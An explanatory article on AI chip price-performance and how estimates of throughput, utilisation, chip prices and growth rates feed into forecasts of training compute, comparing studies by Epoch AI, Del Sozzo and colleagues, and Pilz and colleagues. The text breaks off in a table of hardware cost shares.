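# Projecting the price-performance of AI chips, and what errors do to compute forecasts

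## Throughput, price and training compute: the basic quantities

The price-performance of an AI chip is the amount of computation it can do per second for each dollar it costs. Forecasters estimate this ratio for chips on sale today and project it into coming years. They then combine it with a guess at future spending to estimate how much computation developers will be able to use to train an AI model.

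Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers (often many billions) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the products. Few of these multiplications depend on one another, so a processor can do thousands at the same time. AI accelerators, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, are processors built to do this. An ordinary computer processor can do the same arithmetic, but far less efficiently. Running a finished model, known as inference, uses the same kind of arithmetic and often the same chips.

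Forecasters care about how much computation is used in training because models trained with more of it perform better. In its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models and chips, gives this as the reason for recording it. Computation is also easier to project than most other inputs to AI progress, because companies announce budgets and chip makers publish specifications, while nobody knows what ideas researchers will have in three years.

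### Operations, number formats and peak throughput

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers held in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does per second. Many writers use "FLOPS" for the rate and "FLOPs" for the total, which regularly causes confusion. Multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total counts as two FLOP. Chip makers' data sheets usually follow this convention, and so does Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the organisation fills gaps in its model database.

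A chip's speed depends on how many bits each number takes up. A 32-bit number (FP32) is more precise than a 16-bit one (FP16 or its variant BF16), which is more precise than an 8-bit one (FP8, or INT8 for whole numbers). Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less memory traffic, so a chip can process more of them per second. Neural networks tolerate much of the lost precision.

Peak throughput is the figure on a chip's specification sheet for a stated number format. NVIDIA lists the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 1,979 teraFLOP/s in BF16 (one teraFLOP is 10^12 FLOP), with an asterisk. According to the footnote on the product page, Colfax's *NVIDIA H100*, starred figures assume sparsity and are halved without it. Sparsity lets the chip skip multiplications by zero if the zeros are in the right places. Training runs seldom use it, so the relevant figure is the "dense"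 one, about 990 teraFLOP/s, which forecasters round to 10^15 FLOP/s.

| H100 number format | Bits | Listed peak (tera-operations/s) | Dense peak | Dense peak × bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (tensor core) | 64 | 67 | 67 | about 4,300 |
| FP32 | 32 | 67 | 67 | about 2,100 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 16 | 1,979 | about 990 | about 15,800 |
| FP8 or INT8 | 8 | 3,958 | 1,979 | about 15,800 |

Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit width, as in the last column, allows a comparison between chips quoted at 16-bit and 8-bit speeds. The result is called Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure defined in American export law. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines TPP as peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation, using dense matrices only and taking the highest value among the formats that the chip supports. The H100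 has a TPP of about 15,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) still uses the measure, opening case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000, subject to a limit on memory bandwidth and several other conditions.

Analysts usually measure the total compute of a mixed fleet of chips in H100-equivalents. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, converts chips to this unit by TPP, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares dense 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many of these as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The two methods mostly agree because halving the bit width usually doubles the number of operations per second, but a chip that ran 4-bit arithmetic at three times its 8-bit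 rate would score 1.5 times as high by TPP as by Epoch AI's method. Neither method accounts for memory or the links between chips, which matter a great deal for inference. *Inference Performance Index*, a 2026 report by Jason Li for Epoch AI, includes both in its comparison of chips.

### Achieved throughput and utilisation

Achieved throughput is what a chip delivers on real work, in FLOP/s or, for a language model, in tokens (fragments of words) per second. It falls short of the peak because the chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. *FiDO* (2022), a paper on speeding up language models, uses the standard approximation that achieved FLOP/s is either the peak or memory bandwidth times the number of operations done per byte fetched, whichever is smaller. An H100 can move 3.35 terabytes per second, so a program must do about 295 operations per byte to keep the chip's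 16-bit arithmetic units fully busy (990 teraFLOP/s divided by 3.35 terabytes per second). Large matrix multiplications reuse their numbers enough to reach this level, but steps that do little arithmetic on a lot of data, such as a network's normalisation layers, leave the arithmetic units idle while the data arrives. In a large cluster, network delays and software overhead reduce throughput further.

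Utilisation is achieved throughput as a share of peak. For training, the usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of the infrastructure behind language models, computes it as the model's observed FLOP/s divided by the combined peak of all the chips in the run. The numerator includes only the arithmetic the model itself requires. Many training programs discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, and MFU normally excludes this repeated work even though the chip still has to do it.

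Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation for large distributed training runs at 30–50%. Llama 3.1, Meta's language model, reached 38–43% on H100s, a range that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) adopts for its cost estimates. Utilisation can be lower on newer hardware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady-state pretraining on NVIDIA's B300, and 18% when the average includes the slow warm-up after each restart. The B300's dense BF16 peak is 2,250 teraFLOP/s, so 21% is about 470 teraFLOP/s per chip, while Llama 3.1 got roughly 375 to 425 from each H100. The B300 has 2.3 times the H100's peak, but it did only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as much useful arithmetic per second. The models and software also differed, so the chips alone may not explain the gap, but it suggests some caution about raising peak throughput in a forecast while holding utilisation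 constant.

The gap between 21% and 18% also shows why utilisation and training time have to cover the same period. A forecaster who counts calendar days from the start of a run to its end needs the average utilisation over that whole period, including restarts and stoppages. This will be lower than the steady-state figure that developers tend to report.

### The training-compute identity

Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. There are two ways to estimate it for an existing model. The first is to count the operations. In a standard language model, a forward pass (from input to output) takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. As *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains, each layer then requires two calculations, one for its weights and one for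 its inputs, and each takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass. The total is therefore about 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The second way starts from the hardware. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the formula as training time × number of processors × peak FLOP/s × utilisation. Epoch AI applies it to ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developer reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, equivalent to one V100 chip running for 2,500 days. The V100 has a 16-bit peak of 125 teraFLOP/s. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, and 86,400 seconds in a day, this gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The 16-bit format and the 30% utilisation are both educated guesses. For another model, MedBERT, the developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units, and Epoch AI reckons that these unknowns alone could change the estimate by a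 factor of four.

Epoch AI prefers counting operations where it can, since that needs no assumption about utilisation. A forecaster has no such choice, because the future model has no published parameter count or training set. What the forecaster may have is a budget. Dividing the budget by the cost per chip gives the number of chips, and the hardware formula becomes

training compute = hardware spending × peak FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × seconds of training.

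The second term on the right is price-performance. An illustrative run shows how the pieces fit together:

1. A developer spends $10 billion on hardware at an assumed $50,000 per installed H100, which buys 200,000 chips.
2. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, the cluster has a peak of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Price-performance is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar.
3. At 40% utilisation, it achieves 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
4. One hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the run uses about 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

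By the counting rule, that would be enough to train a trillion-parameter model on about 115 trillion tokens. It is about 85,000 times the estimate for ImageGPT.

The identity is true by definition, so all of the uncertainty lies in its inputs. Because it is a product, an error in any one input changes the total by the same proportion. For example, if utilisation is 21%, as in the Beam run, instead of 40%, the same money and hundred days yield about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

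Price-performance also depends on which costs are counted. Dean estimates the total cost of owning one H100-equivalent in 2023 at $50,000. Epoch AI prices the H100 at $26,000 to $30,000, depending on the year, but that covers only the accelerator and not the server. At $26,000, the chip offers about 3.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Both figures are legitimate, but a forecaster who applies the $26,000 price to a budget that must also pay for servers and buildings will count nearly twice as many chips as the money can buy.

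The $10 billion buys hardware that can still be used after the hundred-day run. If the hardware is used for four years, the run takes up about 7% of its life, so the run's hardware cost is roughly $700 million.

### Effective compute

Developers also learn to do more with each operation. Better architectures and training methods allow a new model to match an old one with fewer FLOP, and forecasters fold this into a quantity called effective compute:

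effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year.

Suppose methods have improved since the reference year, so that the same performance now takes a third of the computation. The gain is then 3, and the illustrative run of 7 × 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of about 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which is how much a developer would have needed to get the same result with the reference year's methods. Cheaper chips raise physical compute but not the gain from better methods, so a forecast of effective compute can be right about hardware and wrong overall, or the reverse.

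### Growth rates and doubling times

A projection needs to know how price-performance changes as well as where it stands. Some authors state the change as an annual growth factor *g* (1.2 for growth of 20% a year) and others as a doubling time *T* in years. The two are interchangeable:

*T* = ln 2 / ln *g*, and *g* = 2^(1/*T*).

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grew 49% a year for recent chip purchases, so *g* is 1.49. At that rate, price-performance doubles every ln 2 / ln 1.49 = 0.693 / 0.399 years, or about every 1.7 years. Dividing 100% by 49% gives just over two years, which is too long because it ignores compounding.

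Growth factors multiply in the same way as the quantities themselves. If spending doubled every year and price-performance grew by a factor of 1.4, training compute would grow by a factor of 2.8, as long as utilisation and the length of runs stayed the same. Analysts commonly hold utilisation fixed. When Epoch AI split the past growth of training compute into its underlying trends, it left utilisation out because the sample and the trend were both small.

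### What a projection has to estimate

A projection of price-performance therefore rests on three estimates: throughput, cost and the rate of improvement. Different evidence bears on each.

Specification sheets give the peak throughput of any chip already on sale, but achieved throughput has to be measured. Engineers can time single operations, called kernels, on existing chips and use the timings to predict how fast a new chip will run them. For specialised chips that have not been built, they can use design studies and simulations. Benchmarks of complete systems come closest to the throughput a buyer gets, because they include the memory, network and software, but they need a working machine.

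None of this evidence includes prices, so forecasters take costs from price lists, reported transactions and company accounts. For chips that Google and Amazon commission for their own use, they rely on estimates of what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. Cost data for servers, buildings and electricity come from separate sources.

Estimating the rate of improvement requires dates, prices and throughputs for a series of chips, so it relies mostly on price and sales records. Even an accurate kernel study or benchmark describes only particular chips at a particular time. It can correct the starting point of a projection, but it helps estimate the slope only if someone repeats it over several generations of hardware and compares the results with what each generation cost.

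## Trends measured from price lists and sales records

Most estimates of how fast price-performance improves come from fitting a line to past chips. A researcher collects the specification, release date and price of each chip, divides peak throughput by price, and plots the logarithm of the result against time. Growth at a constant percentage curves upwards on an ordinary graph, but on a logarithmic one it is a straight line:

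ln(price-performance) = *a* + *b* × year.

The slope *b* is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor, so a slope of 0.282 means growth of 33% a year and a doubling time of 2.46 years.

The simplest version of the method counts each chip model once, so a chip that hardly anyone bought affects the trend line as much as one that sold millions. It also assumes a constant rate of improvement throughout the period. Analysts must choose which chips to include, which number format to use from their specification sheets, and which of several prices to use. Published doubling times range from a year and a half to more than four years, mostly because of these choices.

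### GPUs from 2006 to 2021

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI fitted such lines to 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021. They merged two existing datasets, removed duplicates, and dropped GPUs from before 2006, because those predate general-purpose computing on graphics chips and the researchers could not check their performance figures against data sheets. Throughput is for 32-bit numbers unless the table states otherwise. The last column gives the researchers' doubling times as growth rates.

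| Sample | GPUs | Doubling time in years (95% interval) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 470 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 33% |
| GPUs used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 40% |
| Best price-performance in each month | 57 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 26% |
| GPUs with 16-bit figures, at 16-bit | 91 | 2.30 (1.69–3.62) | 35% |

The machine-learning GPUs seem to have improved faster than the rest, but the sample has only 26 of them, so the interval is wide and easily includes the doubling time for all GPUs. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also suspected that part of the difference came from changes in what laboratories bought. The older GPUs in this group had average price-performance for their time, while the newest had some of the best available. Switching from average chips to good ones gives a one-time gain, after which a buyer's price-performance can improve only as fast as that of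 the good chips. They therefore preferred the doubling time for the whole sample, about 2.5 years, which Ajeya Cotra had also assumed in her 2020 forecast of AI timelines. They considered anything below two years or above three implausible.

The best chips improved more slowly than the average, so the average chip was catching up. At the fitted rates, the gap would have halved over 15 years. The sample also includes gaming cards, so the best value in a given month may well have been a card that nobody would use to build a large cluster.

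Leaving out chips without a known price could have biased the result. To check this, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted a trend in throughput alone to 1,848 GPUs, most of which had no price. The slope was almost the same, although the chips with prices tended to be faster.

### How much the sample and the number format matter

Earlier estimates disagreed far more than the rows of that table. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu list two, published a year apart, for GPUs and 32-bit arithmetic. The Median Group (2018) found that price-performance doubled every 1.5 years, and Bergal (2019) found 4.4 years. Since the processor type and number format were the same, the difference must come from the choice of chips, the prices or the fitting. Some of it came from errors in the Median Group's estimate, which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found and the group then corrected.

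Bergal's doubling time for price-performance varied with the number format. It was 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 years for 16-bit, and 1.8 years for 16-bit fused multiply-add, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Over ten years, these rates multiply price-performance by about 5, 10 and 47. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu doubted the 1.8-year figure because Bergal had followed only the best chip at each point in time, which left nine data points. Their own 91 chips with 16-bit figures showed no significant difference between the 16-bit and 32-bit formats.

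The choice of metric matters for ordinary processors too. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) got a doubling time of 1.7 years when they counted instructions per second, and 2.3 years when they counted floating-point operations.

### NVIDIA's datacenter chips

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) excludes gaming cards and covers 102 datacenter chips, from NVIDIA's first in 2007 to the B300 in 2025. The doubling times in its abstract (1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic and 1.67 for 32-bit) are for throughput per chip. Chip prices rose by 14.8% a year over the same period, so throughput per dollar grew more slowly.

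| | Growth per chip | Doubling time | Growth per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 62% | 1.43 years | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 51% | 1.67 years | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.29 years | 9% | 8.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years | 8% | 9.2 years |

The two halves of the table are consistent. Dividing the annual growth factor for throughput (1.62) by the one for price (1.148) gives 1.41, which matches the researchers' direct fit for 16-bit throughput per dollar. A forecaster who mistook throughput's doubling time of 1.43 years for that of price-performance would project a 127-fold gain over ten years instead of about 31-fold.

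Throughput per chip for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific computing needs but AI does not, doubled every 2.05 years on chips with many 64-bit units and every 3.79 years on the others. NVIDIA has been giving these units less room on its chips, and the B300 has few left.

Memory bandwidth became cheaper much more slowly than arithmetic. At the fitted rates, a dollar buys about 31 times as much 16-bit arithmetic after ten years but only about twice as much memory bandwidth. An operation limited by memory bandwidth would therefore benefit little from the 41% annual growth in arithmetic per dollar.

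The throughput of each year's most powerful chip grew faster than that of the others (69% a year at 16-bit), but its price also rose faster, by 23% a year. As a result, its price-performance grew two to three percentage points more slowly than that of the full range of chips.

Part of the 16-bit trend comes from one-time changes. NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit throughput for the older ones. In 2017 the V100 added tensor cores, units that multiply small tables of numbers in one operation, and peak 16-bit throughput rose to 125 teraFLOP/s, from 19 on the previous year's P100. The 32-bit trend jumped similarly in 2020, when tensor cores began to accept a shortened version of the 32-bit format. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that these rates will last. They regard shorter number formats, and joining several pieces of silicon into one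 large chip, as short-term solutions with diminishing returns.

### Counting dollars instead of chip models

All these studies count each chip once. Epoch AI took a different approach in 2026, and calculated how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For quarter *Q* the formula is

perf/$(*Q*) = Σ (TPP of chip *i* × units of *i* sold in *Q*) / Σ (price of chip *i* × units of *i* sold in *Q*),

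where the sums run over 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. The result is an average of the chips' price-performance, weighted by the money spent on each. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion. Some 53% of it went on NVIDIA's GB300, which offers 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and 26% on the GB200, at 1.76 times. The remaining 21% went on chips that averaged about 3.0 times, so the average for the quarter was 2.32.

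The table below shows the same calculation for every quarter in Epoch AI's published figures. The GB200 and GB300 both belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 at 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023 Q2 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 2024 Q1 | 0.94 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
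| 2024 Q3 | 1.03 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

Fitting a line to the logarithms of these twelve values gives Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year. The 90% interval is 36% to 66%, which means a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. But growth was uneven, with the average rising by only about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling in a year as Blackwell chips replaced the H100.

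This is because Epoch AI gives each chip one price for the whole period, except for the H100, whose price falls slightly each year. Any one chip's inflation-adjusted performance per dollar therefore hardly changes, and nearly all the growth comes from buyers switching to another chip. Actual prices vary between customers and over time, so the true path was probably less abrupt. Epoch AI's prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are also lower than an outside buyer would pay, and its figures count chips when they are sold, which may be some months before they are put into use.

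### What twelve quarters can support

Epoch AI obtained its interval by bootstrap resampling, which refits the line many times to random redraws of the data. This works well when the points scatter randomly around a real trend, but here the early points lie above the line, the middle ones below it and the last ones above it again. In the third quarter of 2024, the fitted value is about 25% too high. The interval therefore measures how well a straight line describes these twelve quarters, not how likely the same rate is to hold for the next twelve.

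The slope depends heavily on the dates chosen. Ending the same calculation at the close of 2024 gives growth of 19% a year, or a doubling time of about four years. Starting it in 2024 and running it to the end of 2025 gives 83%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40%. The mix of chips matters less. Leaving out the H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, raises the original 49% to about 51%.

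The underlying difficulty is that the series contains one full change of chip generation, and the gain in performance per dollar varies between generations. In early 2023, when buyers could get both, the H100 offered only 27% more performance per dollar than its predecessor, the A100. In late 2024 the GB200 offered 91% more than the H100. NVIDIA introduced the three generations in 2020, 2022 and 2024, so the first gain works out to about 13% a year and the second to about 38%. The average over both is 25% a year, half the rate the line gives.

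A longer comparison, however, supports the higher figure. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. That is growth of 49% a year over nine years, the same rate as the fitted line, but the comparison uses only two chips and spans the introduction of tensor cores.

So the series is much better evidence for the level of price-performance than for its growth rate. It gives fairly strong evidence that a dollar bought about two and a half times as much peak performance at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023. Whether growth continues at a rate near 49% depends on when the next generation arrives and what it costs. With Blackwell already accounting for 79% of spending, the average rose by only 2 or 3% in the final quarter, and it could stay nearly flat for a while, as it did in 2023.

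More quarters of data would help, but Epoch AI ended the series in 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete. Epoch AI last updated its hardware database on 19 November 2026 and its sales database on 24 November, according to *AI chips*, the page that lists its data and analyses. The new results on that page are mostly about total capacity. One is that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth reflects both higher spending and better chips, so it can't be used in place of a price-performance figure.

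Jason Li's Inference Performance Index measures capacity for running AI agents, counting memory and the links between chips as well as computing capacity. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. If both figures describe the same purchases, agent capacity per dollar rose about 1.8 times as much as computing capacity per dollar. Trends in peak FLOP/s may therefore have understated recent progress in chips for running agents.

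### A cross-check from AI supercomputers

Data on complete clusters offer another way to estimate the rate. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assembled a dataset of about 500 large clusters of AI chips. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the ten most powerful in the world when they began operating, between January 2019 and March 2025. The 16-bit performance of these leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. Dividing one growth factor by the other gives the growth of performance per dollar:

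2.5 / 1.9 ≈ 1.3, or about 30% a year.

Calculating per chip gives the same answer. Performance per chip and the number of chips each grew 1.6-fold a year. Since total cost grew 1.9-fold, cost per chip grew by a factor of 1.9 / 1.6, or about 1.2, and cost-performance by 1.6 / 1.2, or again about 1.3. When Pilz and colleagues fitted cost-performance directly, they found growth of 36% a year, with a 90% interval of 29% to 42%. For clusters that companies own, growth was 33% a year.

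This series covers twice as long a period as the sales series and includes three generations of NVIDIA chips, the V100, A100 and H100. It ends just as Blackwell was taking over, so it misses most of the jump that dominates the sales figures. That alone could explain much of the difference between 36% and 49%.

It is less independent than it looks, however. Pilz and colleagues used a cluster's reported cost where they could find one, but reported costs came mostly from public-sector machines. For the rest they estimated

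hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85,

where 1.64 covers the rest of the server, 1.23 the network between servers, and 0.85 a bulk discount. The three multipliers together come to 1.71 for every cluster in every year. They raise the level of the cost, but they cancel out of its growth rate. What remains is a trend in chip prices, taken from Epoch AI's own hardware data. If servers and networks have in fact claimed a growing share of the bill since 2019, the price-performance of whole clusters has improved more slowly than the estimate. Pilz and colleagues reckon that 90% of their cost figures are within a factor of three of the truth. Random errors of that size partly average out over dozens of clusters, but an error that drifts with time would tilt the line.

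### Why the rates differ

| Source | What it follows | Years | Throughput measure | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 GPU models | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA datacenter GPUs | 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA datacenter GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
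| Pilz and colleagues | Leading clusters | 2019–2025 | 16-bit | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Pilz and colleagues | Leading clusters | 2019–2025 | Fastest of 32-, 16- and 8-bit | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI | Average purchase | 2023–2025 | TPP | 49% | 1.7 years |

Number format explains much of the spread. Pilz and colleagues get 36% a year if they hold the format at 16 bits and 51% if they take the fastest format that each cluster supports. Over six years, those rates produce a 6-fold and a 12-fold gain. Developers did get much of the extra speed, because they trained in 32-bit formats until the late 2010s, when they moved to 16-bit, and have started to move to 8-bit. But a projection at 51% assumes that formats will keep shrinking, and there are not many bits left to remove.

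Huang's law is named after NVIDIA's chief executive. In a 2024 version, the company claimed a thousandfold gain in AI performance over eight years, or 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the claim compares 16-bit arithmetic on the P100 with 4-bit arithmetic on the B200, and counts sparsity for the B200. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four, and sparsity for another two. Without them the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. That figure still includes the gain from tensor cores and doesn't take price into account.

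TPP, which adjusts for bit width, should remove this effect, so the agreement between Epoch AI's 49% and the 51% for clusters is mostly a coincidence. But TPP doesn't cancel the effect in one important case, the B300, which is the chip used in the GB300. Del Sozzo and colleagues list it at 14,000 trillion operations per second in 4-bit and 4,500 in 8-bit. The 4-bit rate is about three times as high, so the chip's TPP is 56,000 by the first figure and 36,000 by the second.

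Epoch AI seems to have used the GB300's 4-bit rate. It puts the chip at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, whose TPP is about 300, and only the 4-bit figure comes near that. The choice matters because the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending at the end of the series. Using its 8-bit rate instead lowers the growth of the whole series from 49% to about 40% a year. The lower figure seems more suitable for forecasting training compute, unless developers learn to train large models mainly in 4-bit arithmetic.

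Inflation has a smaller effect. Epoch AI's estimate is 49% in constant 2025 dollars and 45% without adjusting for inflation. Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust for inflation, so the fair comparison with their 41% is 45%. Pilz and colleagues do adjust for it, but they use a price index for data processing and hosting, while Epoch AI uses consumer prices.

The trend also depends on whether one tracks the best chip or the average purchase. By Epoch AI's prices, Google's TPU v6e has been the best value in its data since it appeared in the third quarter of 2024. Its performance per dollar went from 5.68 to 5.88 times the H100's by the end of 2025, but that rise comes only from the inflation adjustment, so a forecaster who tracked the best chip would have seen no progress. Over the same five quarters, the performance per dollar of the average purchase rose by 125%. Both rates are correct, but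 the average can improve faster than the best only until buyers catch up. Most buyers also could not purchase a TPU in those years.

Researchers studying similar chips can group them differently. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their results with Epoch AI's studies of 2023 and 2024, which covered 170 devices from several makers and treated tensor-core throughput separately from ordinary throughput. For 16-bit arithmetic, the earlier studies found that throughput per dollar grew 30% a year, against 41% for NVIDIA's datacenter chips alone. For 32-bit arithmetic, the two rates were almost equal, at 30% and 31%, but growth in throughput per chip differed greatly (28% and 51%), so the price trends evidently differed too.

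Prices are the weakest part of this evidence. Del Sozzo and colleagues found them for only 68 of their 102 chips. NVIDIA seldom announces an official price for its best datacenter chips, and large customers negotiate their own, so the researchers call the launch price "more of a theoretical economic notion" than a published number. They calculate that the B300 has 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, while Epoch AI's figures for the closely related GB300 imply about 7.2 times. The B300 and GB300 have nearly identical specifications, so most of this 40% gap must come from the prices. A 40% error in one price changes the annual growth rate by about two percentage points if the rate is calculated from the first and last chips of an 18-year series. Over the eleven quarters from the start to the end of Epoch AI's sales series, the same error could change it by 13 points or more.

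## What the price of a chip includes

Analysts commonly use the word "price" for four different costs, so two estimates of a chip's price can differ by 40% without either being wrong.

| Measure | What it covers | Whose cost it is |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | The chip alone, including the seller's profit | A company that buys from NVIDIA or AMD |
| Production cost | Making the chip, plus any manufacturing partner's profit | A company that designs chips for its own use, such as Google or Amazon |
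| Hourly rent | An hour's use of an installed chip, including the owner's profit | A developer without enough data centres of its own |
| Total cost of ownership | Chip, server, network, building, power and upkeep over the chip's life, usually stated per hour | A company that runs the chips itself |

Switching from one measure of price to another can change a chip's price-performance by a factor of two or more, at least as much as a drop in utilisation from 40% to 20% would.

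### Sale prices and production costs

Epoch AI's sales-weighted series mixes the first two measures. For chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei, it uses what customers pay. Google and Amazon built their chips mainly for their own data centres, so for those it uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its chip sales data, explains how it estimates what Google pays for its TPUs. Google designs the architecture, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other hardware, which is $1,600 to $1,900 for the TPU v6e. It then accounts for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the selling price left after production costs. At a 60% margin, Broadcom would charge 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times, what the chip costs to make.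 The margin is uncertain, so Epoch AI simulates a range of values and gets a median price to Google of $4,100.

At its 2025 price of $26,000, an H100 costs 6.3 times as much as a v6e. The v6e has about 93% of the H100's Total Processing Performance, so its performance per dollar is 5.9 times as high. That advantage comes entirely from its lower price. The same is true of Amazon's Trainium2, which has about two-thirds of the H100's performance but costs Amazon about $4,000, giving it 4.4 times the H100's performance per dollar.

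An outside buyer would get less for the money because Google would charge a margin. If Google resold the v6e at a gross margin of *m*, the score would be 5.88 × (1 − *m*).

| Price of a TPU v6e | | Performance per dollar (H100 at $26,000 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $1,750 | 13.8 |
| Price to Google | $4,100 | 5.9 |
| With a 30% margin for Google | $5,900 | 4.1 |
| With a 50% margin | $8,200 | 2.9 |
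| With a 75% margin, about the same as NVIDIA's | $16,400 | 1.5 |

A sale of the next TPU suggests which row is realistic. Broadcom is selling 400,000 TPUv7s in finished racks to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, values them at about $10 billion, or $25,000 a chip. Epoch AI puts Google's own cost at about $12,000 for the bare module. Even if the rest of the rack cost nothing, the margin over Google's cost would be only 52%. The 50% row is therefore probably near the top of the range for a large customer. At that margin, the customer would still get about three times as much peak performance per dollar from a v6e as from an H100.

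The comparison changes again if NVIDIA's chips are priced the same way as Google's. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make and that customers pay $33,000 to $42,000 for the version in a GB200. At the sale price, the GB200 scores 1.76, less than a third of the v6e's 5.9. At production cost it would score about 10, so an NVIDIA data centre filled with its own chips would beat Google's. But with both chips at production cost, the v6e is ahead by only about 35%. Production cost also excludes the designers' salaries, which NVIDIA has to recover from its customers.

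The pricing choice matters much less for the market as a whole, because most of the money goes to NVIDIA and its prices largely determine the average. If the v6e and Trainium2 had cost 2.5 times as much in the last quarter of 2025, the average dollar would have bought about 7% less performance. Epoch AI groups the other TPUs with chips from several companies, so raising the price of that entire group too gives an upper limit, a 23% reduction.

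Those prices are uncertain too. NVIDIA's chief executive said the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates from NVIDIA's accounts that the same chips sold for about $126 billion, which would be closer to $30,000 each. Some discounts also don't appear in any price list. Patel and colleagues argue that NVIDIA would rather invest in its biggest customers than cut its prices, and estimate that OpenAI has in effect saved about 30% on its NVIDIA chips.

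### Servers, networks and what companies spend

A chip needs a server, and a training cluster needs a network to link the servers. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each part contributed to the cost of the largest training runs up to 2023.

| Component | Average share of hardware and energy cost |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 44% |
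| Rest of the server, including markup | 29% |
| Network between servers | 17% |
| Energy | 9% |

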